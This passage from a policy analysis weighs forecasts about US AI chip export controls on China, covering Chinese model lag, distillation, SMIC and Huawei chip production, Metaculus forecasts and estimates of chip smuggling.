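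By the same rule, a lag of seven months corresponds to a compute disadvantage of only about 2.2 times. But individual models' scores track training compute only loosely. On Epoch AI's index, the March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5 and R1 scored 139.3, while xAI's Grok 3, which used about a hundred times as much training compute as V3, scored 138.7. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within about two and a half points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute, although the estimate of Grok 4's compute is speculative.

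One reason is that the largest US training runs did not produce the best US models. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 on the index, although its training run was much smaller.

Followers also have less to discover. DeepSeek could start out knowing that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was worth the money, which OpenAI had to find out for itself. Later stages of training have also become a bigger source of progress. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3, so Moonshot gained three months of progress without starting from scratch.

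A very large undisclosed run behind Qwen4-Max would mean that compute mattered more than the open-weight models suggest.

### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

A week after R1 came out, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei disagreed. He wrote that DeepSeek's chip shortage was not much worse than that of US companies, that its engineers were simply very talented, and that the controls were not the main reason for their inventions.

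DeepSeek's founder had named the chip ban as his main problem six months earlier, which casts doubt on Amodei's claim that the company was hardly constrained. But a chip shortage is not needed to explain DeepSeek's use of mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic, because both save money for any developer. Amodei wrote that every leading US developer regularly finds such savings too.

The shrinking lag fits the idea that scarcity helps, but also several other explanations. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If shortages made Chinese developers faster, Moonshot should expect shorter gaps. Companies have reasons to exaggerate the harm a rule does them, but Moonshot's statement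 is still stronger evidence than the shrinking lag, and it suggests that compute limits the company's pace.

The controls failed by one standard, because they didn't keep Chinese models years behind. But that doesn't show they had no effect, since nobody knows how good DeepSeek's models would have been if it could have bought as many H100s as it wanted.

### Did the test come too early?

Amodei also argued that DeepSeek's success did not test the stricter rules. Nvidia had probably shipped the H800s before they were banned in October 2023. The reported fleet also included H20s, which were still legal in January 2025, and some H100s, which must have been smuggled. He thought this mixture showed that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have used only H100s. He expected the gap in clusters to "grow greatly" with the next generation of chips.

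This was a good objection in January 2025 because DeepSeek had trained V3 about a year after the ban on the H800, and a cluster lasts several years. It also led to a prediction we can now check. If DeepSeek was relying on old stock, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as that stock aged.

Amodei was right about the clusters, but Chinese models did not fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three years after the October 2023 rule and was closer to the best US models than R1 had been.

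Defenders of the controls can reply that the ban has still not had a fair test, because Chinese companies kept getting compute by buying H20s, smuggling chips and renting capacity abroad. Moonshot's warning suggests that the rentals matter a good deal. This reply is plausible, but it differs from the January 2025 argument that the existing rules would work given time. The claim is now that they will work once Washington closes the remaining gaps. The November 2026 rules on rented compute should provide a better test. If Moonshot is right about its release schedule, their effect should be visible by the end of 2027.

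Amodei's larger forecast was for 2026 and 2027. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, that several US companies would have them, and that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them too. The outcome so far is between the two he described, because China has millions of chips in total but they are spread across many companies.

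### Do efficiency gains favour whoever has more chips?

Amodei's most general argument was that cheaper training does not reduce the value of chips. Suppose a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train and one that solves 60% costs $100 million. A method that doubles efficiency cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million. Companies then spend the same amount or more to train a better model, because it is worth so much to them. American developers would adopt DeepSeek's methods and apply them to far more chips.

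Amodei also thought V3's low cost was to be expected. If costs fell fourfold each year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. He judged V3 to be weaker by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for the two models also differ by a factor of eight, although its figure for Claude is speculative. V3 therefore seems to continue the trend. Amodei wrote that the new development was that a Chinese company was the first to reach the expected cost.

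The argument explains why DeepSeek did not end the American lead, but it doesn't imply that the lead should grow. If a method doubles everyone's efficiency, a company with ten times as many chips as a rival still has ten times as much effective compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar amount of ability, the gap in ability between them stays the same.

The record matches this surprisingly well. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Qwen3-Max, at 145.3, and the best US model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0, a gap of 8.7 points or about eight months. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. The trailing models were about as far behind in ability as before, but the leading models were gaining that many points in half the time. A shorter lag in months therefore doesn't prove that China is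 catching up. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure covers open-weight models from all countries.

The best US models have kept improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The US advantage in chips grew after January 2025, and by Amodei's reasoning the gap in ability should have grown too. It apparently did not, so Chinese developers must have made up the difference in some other way.

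### How much came from copying American models?

One possible reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of another. The technique is normal, and DeepSeek used it to pass the reasoning skills of its R1 series on to V3. The dispute is over Chinese developers who collect American models' answers without permission. Amodei took no position on such reports in January 2025, but *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was saying Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way. In November, a joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

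Anthropic sells the models in question and was lobbying for tighter export controls, so its account needs support from elsewhere. Some comes from The Business Times' sources, who describe the Chinese side and also count the American crackdown on distillation as a threat to Chinese development. Distillation would also explain why Chinese models stay close behind the leaders but have not overtaken them, since it trains a model on the outputs of one that already exists.

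Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance is harder to explain by training on American models' outputs. When it came out, it outscored GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the Intelligence Index. It was released only 52 days after Fable 5.1, so Moonshot would have had little time to copy that model, though it could have learned from earlier ones. No one has publicly measured how much of Kimi's score, or Qwen4-Max's, comes from American outputs.

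Cybersecurity offers an indirect test of whether copying US models' answers matters. US companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so Chinese developers have fewer useful answers to copy. If copying were important, they should lag more in this field, and they do, by six to seven months instead of about three. But this may be because Moonshot trained Kimi K3 less for this work. Bogaart and colleagues report that another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in an Epoch AI test.

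The reason for the narrow gap affects how soon China could close it if US developers paused. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from the country's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. If US developers slowed down, the homegrown part would keep growing, while distillation would have less new material to draw on. Two countries that are both four months behind today could therefore take very different amounts of time to catch up with a leader that paused.

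## How did forecasts of Chinese-made AI chips turn out?

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times as many as the US Commerce Department had thought possible. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, but these would provide less than 4% as much computing power as the chips Nvidia ships that year. Skeptics underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but the chips provide less computing power than people who expected it to catch up had predicted. Many Ascends also contain foreign parts, so whether some forecasts were right depends on what counts as a Chinese chip.

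### SMIC's factories after October 2022

Allen's October 2022 paper for CSIS described the new rules as an attempt to put SMIC's 14-nanometre production line out of business. He also made predictions, calling the rules a "devastating blow for the makers of advanced chips in China". He thought SMIC and the memory maker YMTC might have to slow or halt advanced production without American spare parts and engineers. Even if they kept going, he wrote, other Chinese companies and factories were unlikely to join them "anytime soon".

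On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre main processor made by SMIC. Chinese state media declared that American "extreme suppression" had failed. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* called the chip a legitimate breakthrough and concluded that SMIC's best technology had advanced, although the 2022 rule was meant to push Chinese production back to processes older than 14 nanometres.

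Allen's forecast went wrong partly because SMIC was further ahead than he thought. He wrote that it had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. But by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips for mining cryptocurrency, which are easier to make than phone processors. To make phone processors, SMIC mainly needed more practice with machines it already owned, and it had been working on the improved process, called N+2, since at least early 2020.

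SMIC owned those machines because the earlier restrictions had a large gap. From December 2020, US policy was to refuse SMIC equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. Hardly any equipment fits that description, since as much as 90% of the tools in a 14-nanometre factory can also make 7-nanometre chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. The restriction did cover EUV lithography machines, but a factory can make 7-nanometre chips without them by using older deep ultraviolet machines to expose the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips this way by 2018.

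Allen did better on YMTC, which had to give up, at least for a time, its plans for a more advanced memory chip. He was also right for about three years that SMIC would have few Chinese competitors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, reported that in September 2025 SMIC was still the only Chinese company making advanced processors in high volume. But Huawei was by then building its own factories. It had bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some reports suggested that its factories could produce more than SMIC in 2026. Allen had noted in 2022 that China was hoarding equipment and that the consequences were not yet clear.

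Other forecasters were more definite than Allen and less accurate. Sheehan expected the controls to have a "truly devastating" effect by October 2025 on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. The forecast was good for imports but poor for manufacturing, because SMIC introduced better processes and expanded. The analysts who thought the rules would set Chinese chipmakers back by generations were also wrong.

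### Has SMIC reached 5 nanometres?

In 2023, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei and SMIC would produce a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026, and large AI chips soon afterwards. The forecast came close to being right, even though Washington tightened the restrictions that SemiAnalysis had assumed would stay the same.

SMIC's best process in mass production is N+3. Node names are partly marketing, and sources disagree about how to classify this one. Epoch AI calls it a 7-nanometre node in one passage and groups it with 5- to 7-nanometre processes in another. TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm, refers to a "third-gen 7nm node" from SMIC in its newsletter *The Chip Insider*. Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026. If N+3 counts as 5 nanometres, the part of the forecast about large AI chips came true on time.

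Transistor density is a better measure of a chip process than its name. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million or so of TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A LessWrong commenter gave China less than a 1% chance of having a world-leading factory by 2032, and that forecast has not been proved wrong so far.

### Why a phone chip was weak evidence about AI chips

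The phone chip in the Mate60 Pro led many people to expect large numbers of Chinese AI chips soon, but AI chips are much larger than phone chips, which makes them harder to produce. Manufacturers print many copies of a chip's circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer and cut it into pieces called dies. Defects fall on the wafer more or less at random, and one in the wrong place ruins a die, so a large die is much more likely to fail than a small one.

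Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9020, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies work, the share of working dies (the yield) for any other size on the same process is roughly:

Yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

For a die of 800 square millimetres, near the largest anyone can print, the exponent is 5.8 and the yield is 12%. The dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, measure about 665 square millimetres, which gives a yield of 18%. The 70% is an assumption, but the steep fall in yield with size does not depend on it.

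This probably explains why Huawei gave up some speed per chip on the Ascend 950 by making its dies smaller than the 910C's, at about 400 square millimetres each. Both chips use two dies. By the same formula, 35% of the smaller dies would work. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of them, so each wafer SMIC makes would produce roughly three times as many good dies.

### The Metaculus tournament

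The forecasting site Metaculus collected explicit probabilities, whereas most of the forecasts above are phrases that need interpreting. The tournament described in Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) opened on 6 December 2023, seven weeks after the US government announced its second rule. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote the questions, and a second round followed in January 2024. The 27 questions across both rounds have deadlines up to 2033. Most drew only 20 to 70 forecasters, and there was no prize money.

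Four of the yes/no questions have known results. The table gives each forecast's Brier score, on which lower is better.

| Question | Crowd's forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier Chinese AI model before 2027 | 81% | Yes, February 2024 | 0.04 |
| A large Chinese order of AI chips from the US or its allies before 2027 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| A Chinese frontier model trained on US cloud compute before 2025 | 15% | No | 0.02 |
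| US restrictions on Chinese access to cloud compute before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

Some of the questions were not much of a test, so the average of 0.08 is less impressive than it looks. The two about cloud compute were on whether something new would happen within a year, and the answer to such questions is usually "no". The first question, Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024), resolved five weeks after it opened.

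The crowd did worst on the question closest to chip supply. According to Metaculus, in October 2024 it gave a 31% chance that a Chinese firm would make a large order of American or allied chips, a forecast that scores 0.48. Chinese companies were buying about a million H20s that year. The forecasters may have expected such purchases but doubted that anyone would credibly report a single order large enough to count.

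DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023) asked for numbers instead of a yes or no in *How many 8"-equivalent wafers will SMIC ship in each quarter of 2024?* This question attracted only eight forecasters, as did one on SMIC's revenue from its larger wafers, so neither provides much evidence about the judgement of a crowd.

The other questions are mostly still open. The first column of forecasts dates from about a year after the tournament began, when the Mate60 Pro had already been public for some time.

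| Question | Deadline | October 2024 to January 2025 | July to November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese process with over 150 million transistors per mm² | 1 January 2027 | 72% | 75% | 21% |
| Large order of Chinese-made AI chips | End of 2026 | 95% | 99.9% | – |
| Chinese frontier model trained mainly on Chinese chips | End of 2026 | 54% | 80% | – |
| Chinese-made immersion lithography machine in volume production | End of 2027 | 68% | 80% | 37% |
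| Chinese foundry worth at least 20% as much as TSMC | 2028 | 30% | – | 23% |
| Volume production at 5 nm or below | End of 2029 | 98% | 99% | 85% |
| The same at 3 nm or below | End of 2029 | 81% | 90% | 75% |
| The same at 2 nm or below | End of 2029 | 28% | 47% | 44% |
| Volume production with EUV lithography | End of 2032 | 80% | – | 87% |
| Chinese firm markets an EUV machine | End of 2032 | – | 85% | 90% |
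| Chinese foundry with at least 20% of the world market | End of 2032 | 55% | 70% | 53% |
| Nvidia has AI chips made in China | End of 2032 | – | 5% | 8% |

The forecasters became more confident in Chinese manufacturing during 2025 and then much less confident. The biggest change was on transistor density, where the median forecast in July 2025 was 75%, with the middle half of forecasters between 65% and 86%, according to Metaculus. By June 2026 the median had dropped to 21%, according to the list of related questions on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*.

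The density question closes on 1 January 2027. If Epoch AI's figure of 113 million is right, the answer is clearly no, because SMIC would need to fit a third more transistors in the same area for a yes. Even its next process, N+4, should reach only about 137 million. If the question resolves no, the 75% forecast would score 0.56 and the later 21% forecast would score 0.04.

At an engineering conference in 2026, however, Huawei gave a transistor density of 155 million for its 2025 phone chip, which is above the threshold. It claims 238 million for its 2026 phone chip, but that figure includes two stacked layers of transistors divided by the area of one. The 155 million figure involves no stacking, so Huawei and Epoch AI are probably counting transistors differently. If Metaculus accepts Huawei's number, the crowd had the right answer in 2025 and later moved away from it.

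The fall in the forecast for lithography machines is less certain than the table suggests. An immersion machine, the best deep ultraviolet equipment, prints through a thin layer of water. Metaculus asked whether a Chinese-made one would be in volume production before 2028, but the short title beside the 37% forecast says 2026, so some of the forecasters who lowered the number may have had an earlier deadline in mind.

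The Metaculus question on large domestic orders looks settled in practice, but in September 2025 it was still open, with a forecast of 99.9%. It requires a credible report of one order for more than 20,000 AI chips designed and fabricated in China. Huawei's output was already far above that, but an Ascend with a processor die from Taiwan may not qualify, which could be one reason why the question was still open.

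Forecasters also grew more confident that a Chinese developer would train a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips, putting the chance at 54% in October 2024 and 80% a year later. The evidence since then is mixed. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on Ascends, but DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on them. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Whether the forecast proves right may depend on how good a model has to be to count as "frontier".

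Metaculus forecasters did not expect Chinese-made AI chips to sell widely abroad. In October 2025, they gave a 14% chance that Microsoft's cloud business would buy such chips before 2028, and a 29% chance that the French company OVH would.

### How many Ascends did Huawei make in 2025?

The US Commerce Department said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September, Patel and colleagues called that number "significantly off the mark" and forecast 805,000. Epoch AI's later estimate is 800,000.

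SemiAnalysis therefore appears to have been almost exactly right, and the US government wrong by a factor of four. The match between 805,000 and 800,000 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two figures may not be independent. Huawei publishes no count, Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on outside analysts' estimates, and SemiAnalysis is one of the main sources in the field. Even so, the government's figure of 200,000 is hard to believe as a forecast of Huawei's total shipments. Patel and colleagues put the 2024 total at 507,000, so 200,000 would have meant a 60% fall in a year when Chinese companies badly wanted chips.

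The department may have been counting something else. An AI chip such as the 910C combines processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package, and Huawei had large supplies of both from abroad.

The processor dies came from TSMC. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei got around them by ordering through another company, Sophgo. Epoch AI values the 7-nanometre wafers Huawei obtained in 2024 at roughly $500 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies, and write that its production would have been much lower without this "die bank".

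A rough calculation shows how far those dies could go:

1. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B contains one. SemiAnalysis's 2025 forecast was for 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 910Bs, which need 1.46 million dies.
2. Most of the 507,000 chips shipped in 2024 were 910Bs. Depending on the exact mix, they needed between 0.5 and 0.8 million dies.
3. The two years together therefore took 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, the total rises to between 2.5 and 2.8 million.

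Huawei could therefore have made every Ascend it shipped in 2024 and 2025 without any dies from SMIC. It did use some, since SMIC was certainly making Ascend dies, but the number of finished chips is almost no help in estimating how many dies SMIC made.

The memory came mostly from South Korea. The press had been discussing restrictions on HBM sales for months before the United States announced its ban on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung alone sent China 7 million stacks, according to Patel and colleagues, and China's total stockpile reached 13 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips.

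Whether the official forecast was wrong depends on which chips it covered:

| What counts as Huawei's 2025 output | Estimated number | The official ceiling of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All finished Ascends, whatever the source of their parts | About 800,000 | Far too low |
| Ascends with a processor die made in China | Unknown; 0 to 800,000 on the die count alone | Possibly right |
| Ascends with Chinese dies and Chinese HBM | Close to zero | Technically right, but much too high as an estimate |

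The ceiling makes most sense as an estimate of what SMIC could supply, but SemiAnalysis disagrees with it even on that reading. It expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would have to wait for memory. The same article also estimates that China could make 1.175 million chips with unlimited memory, so its view of SMIC's capacity was not very precise.

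If the higher figures are roughly accurate, SemiAnalysis was also right in its 2023 forecast that SMIC would make A100-class chips in significant volumes by September 2025. But a firm's later estimates are not ideal evidence for its own earlier forecast. An independent teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory.

The distinction hardly helped anyone using the official number to judge China's supply of compute, because a data centre can use an Ascend just as well if its dies came from Taiwan. The source of the parts matters for the following years, when the stocks run out.

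### The memory shortage of 2026

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei's production of Ascend chips in 2026. They thought China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Without access to more foreign HBM, they wrote, Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026, and without smuggling it would make fewer than in 2025.

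Epoch AI instead expects output to nearly double. It builds its estimate of 1.5 million chips from the memory that Huawei could find:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

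SemiAnalysis came close on the number of chips with Chinese HBM, the quantity it studied most carefully. It forecast 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000. The match is partly luck, because the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes carries 96 gigabytes of memory and a 910C carries 128, so the same supply of HBM equips more 950DTs. Epoch AI also relies on SemiAnalysis for CXMT's capacity, so again the two estimates are not independent.

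Half of the chips in Epoch AI's total contain the cheaper kind of memory found in phones and graphics cards. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had considered that China might use this memory, but wrote that it was unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei put it in the 950PR, a chip designed for the first stage of answering a question, when a model processes the whole prompt at once. Slow memory does less harm at this stage, which takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little movement of data. The model then writes the answer piece by piece, and has to read its parameters from memory again for each piece. Huawei kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

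The foreign stockpile also lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 used about 7.6 million, allowing for packages that failed, and that the remaining 2.8 million would supply about 280,000 910Cs. It also estimates that memory smuggled during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, bringing the total to 430,000.

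SemiAnalysis's claim that Huawei could not reach a million chips without more foreign HBM may still be correct. Epoch AI's figures add up to 990,000 chips when all those with foreign memory are excluded. That is too close to a million to judge the claim, particularly as Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative" and infers which memory the 950PR uses from a photograph and the chip's specifications. The separate prediction that output would fall without smuggling looks wrong, because Huawei would have beaten its 2025 total even using only Chinese memory.

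Huawei's expectations agree with the higher number. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported a plan for 750,000 950PRs. Epoch AI cites both reports but uses the second as an input to its estimate, so only the first can serve as a check on the total, and it reflects Huawei's hopes for its own sales. The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of the year, and delays to it could leave the final count below 1.5 million.

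### From chips to compute

The forecast that matters most for AI is the amount of computing power these chips add. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into about 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e:

- Nvidia makes about 3.9 times as many chips.
- The average Nvidia chip is worth 3.9 H100e and the average Ascend 0.59, a ratio of about 6.6.
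- Multiplying the two gives a gap of about 26 times, so Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's.

The share is no higher than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. This compares one year's flow for two companies, not two countries.

Counting chips also exaggerates Huawei's growth. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, while the older 910C counts as about 0.8. As the mix shifted towards the 950, the number of chips rose by about 90% from 2025 to 2026, but total compute rose by only about 60%. In the compute estimate, each 910B counts as an A100, or about a third of an H100.

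H100e understates Huawei's chips a little, as it does the H20, because it ignores memory. The 950DT has about as much memory bandwidth as an H100. By Epoch AI's figures, the 950DTs with Chinese HBM have 1.4% of the memory bandwidth that Nvidia will ship in 2026. All of Huawei's chips together have about four times as much as those 950DTs, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total, which is only a little above their 3.8% share in H100e. Huawei's weaker software, however, makes its chips less useful than H100e suggests.

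The gap in speed between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips has widened since 2024, as Allen predicted. Aschenbrenner estimated that year that an H100 was about three times as fast as an Ascend 910B. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, although that comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic, at which Nvidia's newer chips are especially fast. For Chinese-made chips, SMIC's less dense process and Huawei's choice of smaller dies are more likely causes than the fixed limit on chip sales that Allen had in mind.

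Aschenbrenner was about right on cost. He thought American chips offered two to three times as much performance per dollar as Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 times, assuming a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. He also saw "a very reasonable chance" that China would make 7-nanometre chips at large scale within a few years. China now makes the processor dies at that scale, but he did not foresee that memory would limit the supply of finished chips.

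Jensen Huang predicted in 2023 that China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones. It has built more of them, and the critics whom Allen answered in 2022 were right that a ban would bring customers to Chinese designers. Huang has also claimed that China is right behind the United States, a remark that Blablová and Rahman quote and reject. Huawei's output does not support that claim. The chips with Chinese HBM, which come closest to a product independent of foreign suppliers, total only about 120,000 H100e in 2026, and Nvidia's total is nearly 200 times as large.

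The memory ban explains only part of that gap. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. SemiAnalysis favours tighter controls, so it has some reason to stress how much production the existing ones prevented. But even 5 million 910Cs would equal only about 4 million H100e, around a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship.

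## How did forecasts of chip smuggling turn out?

Smugglers probably brought about 280,000 controlled AI chips into China in 2025, though this figure is an estimate because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The most detailed forecast, published in October 2023, had a median of 5,500 chips, which was too low by a factor of about fifty. It correctly predicted how smugglers would get the chips. It is also one of the few early forecasts that anyone can score properly, because it gave a number, a date, an interval and conditions.

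### The forecast of October 2023

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated how many cutting-edge chips smugglers could bring in during 2025. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 150 to 200,000 chips, and they put the probability of more than 25,000 at about 20%. They thought 25,000 new chips a year could sustain at least one Chinese AI laboratory. By one estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about that many A100s.

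The forecast had two main conditions. "China-linked actors", meaning anyone with even the tacit backing of the Chinese state, would try to smuggle chips on a large scale, and the United States would add no new measures against smuggling. The authors wrote that these assumptions made their figure higher than their unconditional best guess. They expected only hundreds of controlled chips to reach China in 2023.

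This was a high forecast for its time. The only earlier estimate the authors knew of had a median of 50 smuggled A100s a year. Grunewald later pointed out that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spent years insisting there was no evidence of any smuggling.

### Two routes through other countries

In the first route, smugglers set up many small shell companies, which exist only on paper, in countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam. Each shell company poses as a start-up or a trading firm and buys about 100 chips a year from a local Nvidia distributor. The smugglers then relabel the chips and ship them to China. Grunewald and Aird counted 21 distributors in likely countries, expected 1.7 times as many by 2025, and assumed that 60% of them would be selling to smugglers at any time, each to three shell companies. Multiplying these central values gives about 6,300 chips, but their simulation gave a median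 of 1,500.

The second route uses a few front companies, which do some real business as cover. Smugglers open small cloud providers, order servers in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, keep some for genuine customers and send the rest to China. The authors assumed two such fronts, each buying 8,000 chips a year and sending on 80% of them, with 2% lost on the way:

2 × 8,000 × 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips

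Their simulation gave a median of 14,000 for this route and a 33% chance of more than 25,000. Their overall forecast was lower, at 5,500, partly because they had a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks.

### How researchers estimated the real number

The first serious estimate of actual smuggling came from one of the forecasters. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist ran a simulation based on factors such as the number of vendors and how many chips each one sells, and took the values for these from press investigations.

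Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips on average and those selling cards had about 400. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the total would be about 98,000 chips. Few sellers gave such figures and some listings were probably fake, so they treated the result mainly as evidence that a market existed.

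ChinaTalk's cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100e builds on the earlier estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each of those chips as one H100 and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a similar simulation. Its median for 2025 had been 240,000 H100e until prosecutors announced a single large case involving the server maker Supermicro.

Epoch AI used two methods, one for each end of the trade. The first starts with chips that have gone missing outside China. A rough version of the calculation runs like this:

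1. Indictments and press reports allege the diversion or disappearance of about 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Supermicro's servers account for 141,000 of these and the cloud company Megaspeed's for 111,000.
2. Some of those chips may never have reached China. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others did, the total is about 191,000.
3. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 80% of the reporting is accurate, which leaves about 153,000.
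4. It also assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation gave a median of 530,000. The estimate depends most on the detection rate: the rough calculation would give 1.5 million at a rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about 25% and 33% of cases are detected.

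The second method estimates sales inside China. For 2024 Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000. For 2025 it allowed for bigger sellers, because the Financial Times had reported that one reseller sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years.

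Epoch AI blended the two methods' estimates to get its headline figure of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either method's alone, which is reasonable only if their errors tend to be independent. But the methods draw on some of the same press investigations and may count some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

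### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Supermicro, including a co-founder, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors did not name the company itself. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia, from which brokers moved most of them to China.

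The indictment gives a dollar figure only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. One reason to think the total was larger is that, according to prosecutors, the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, of Bangkok. Grunewald writes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips and assumes that between half and all of them reached China.

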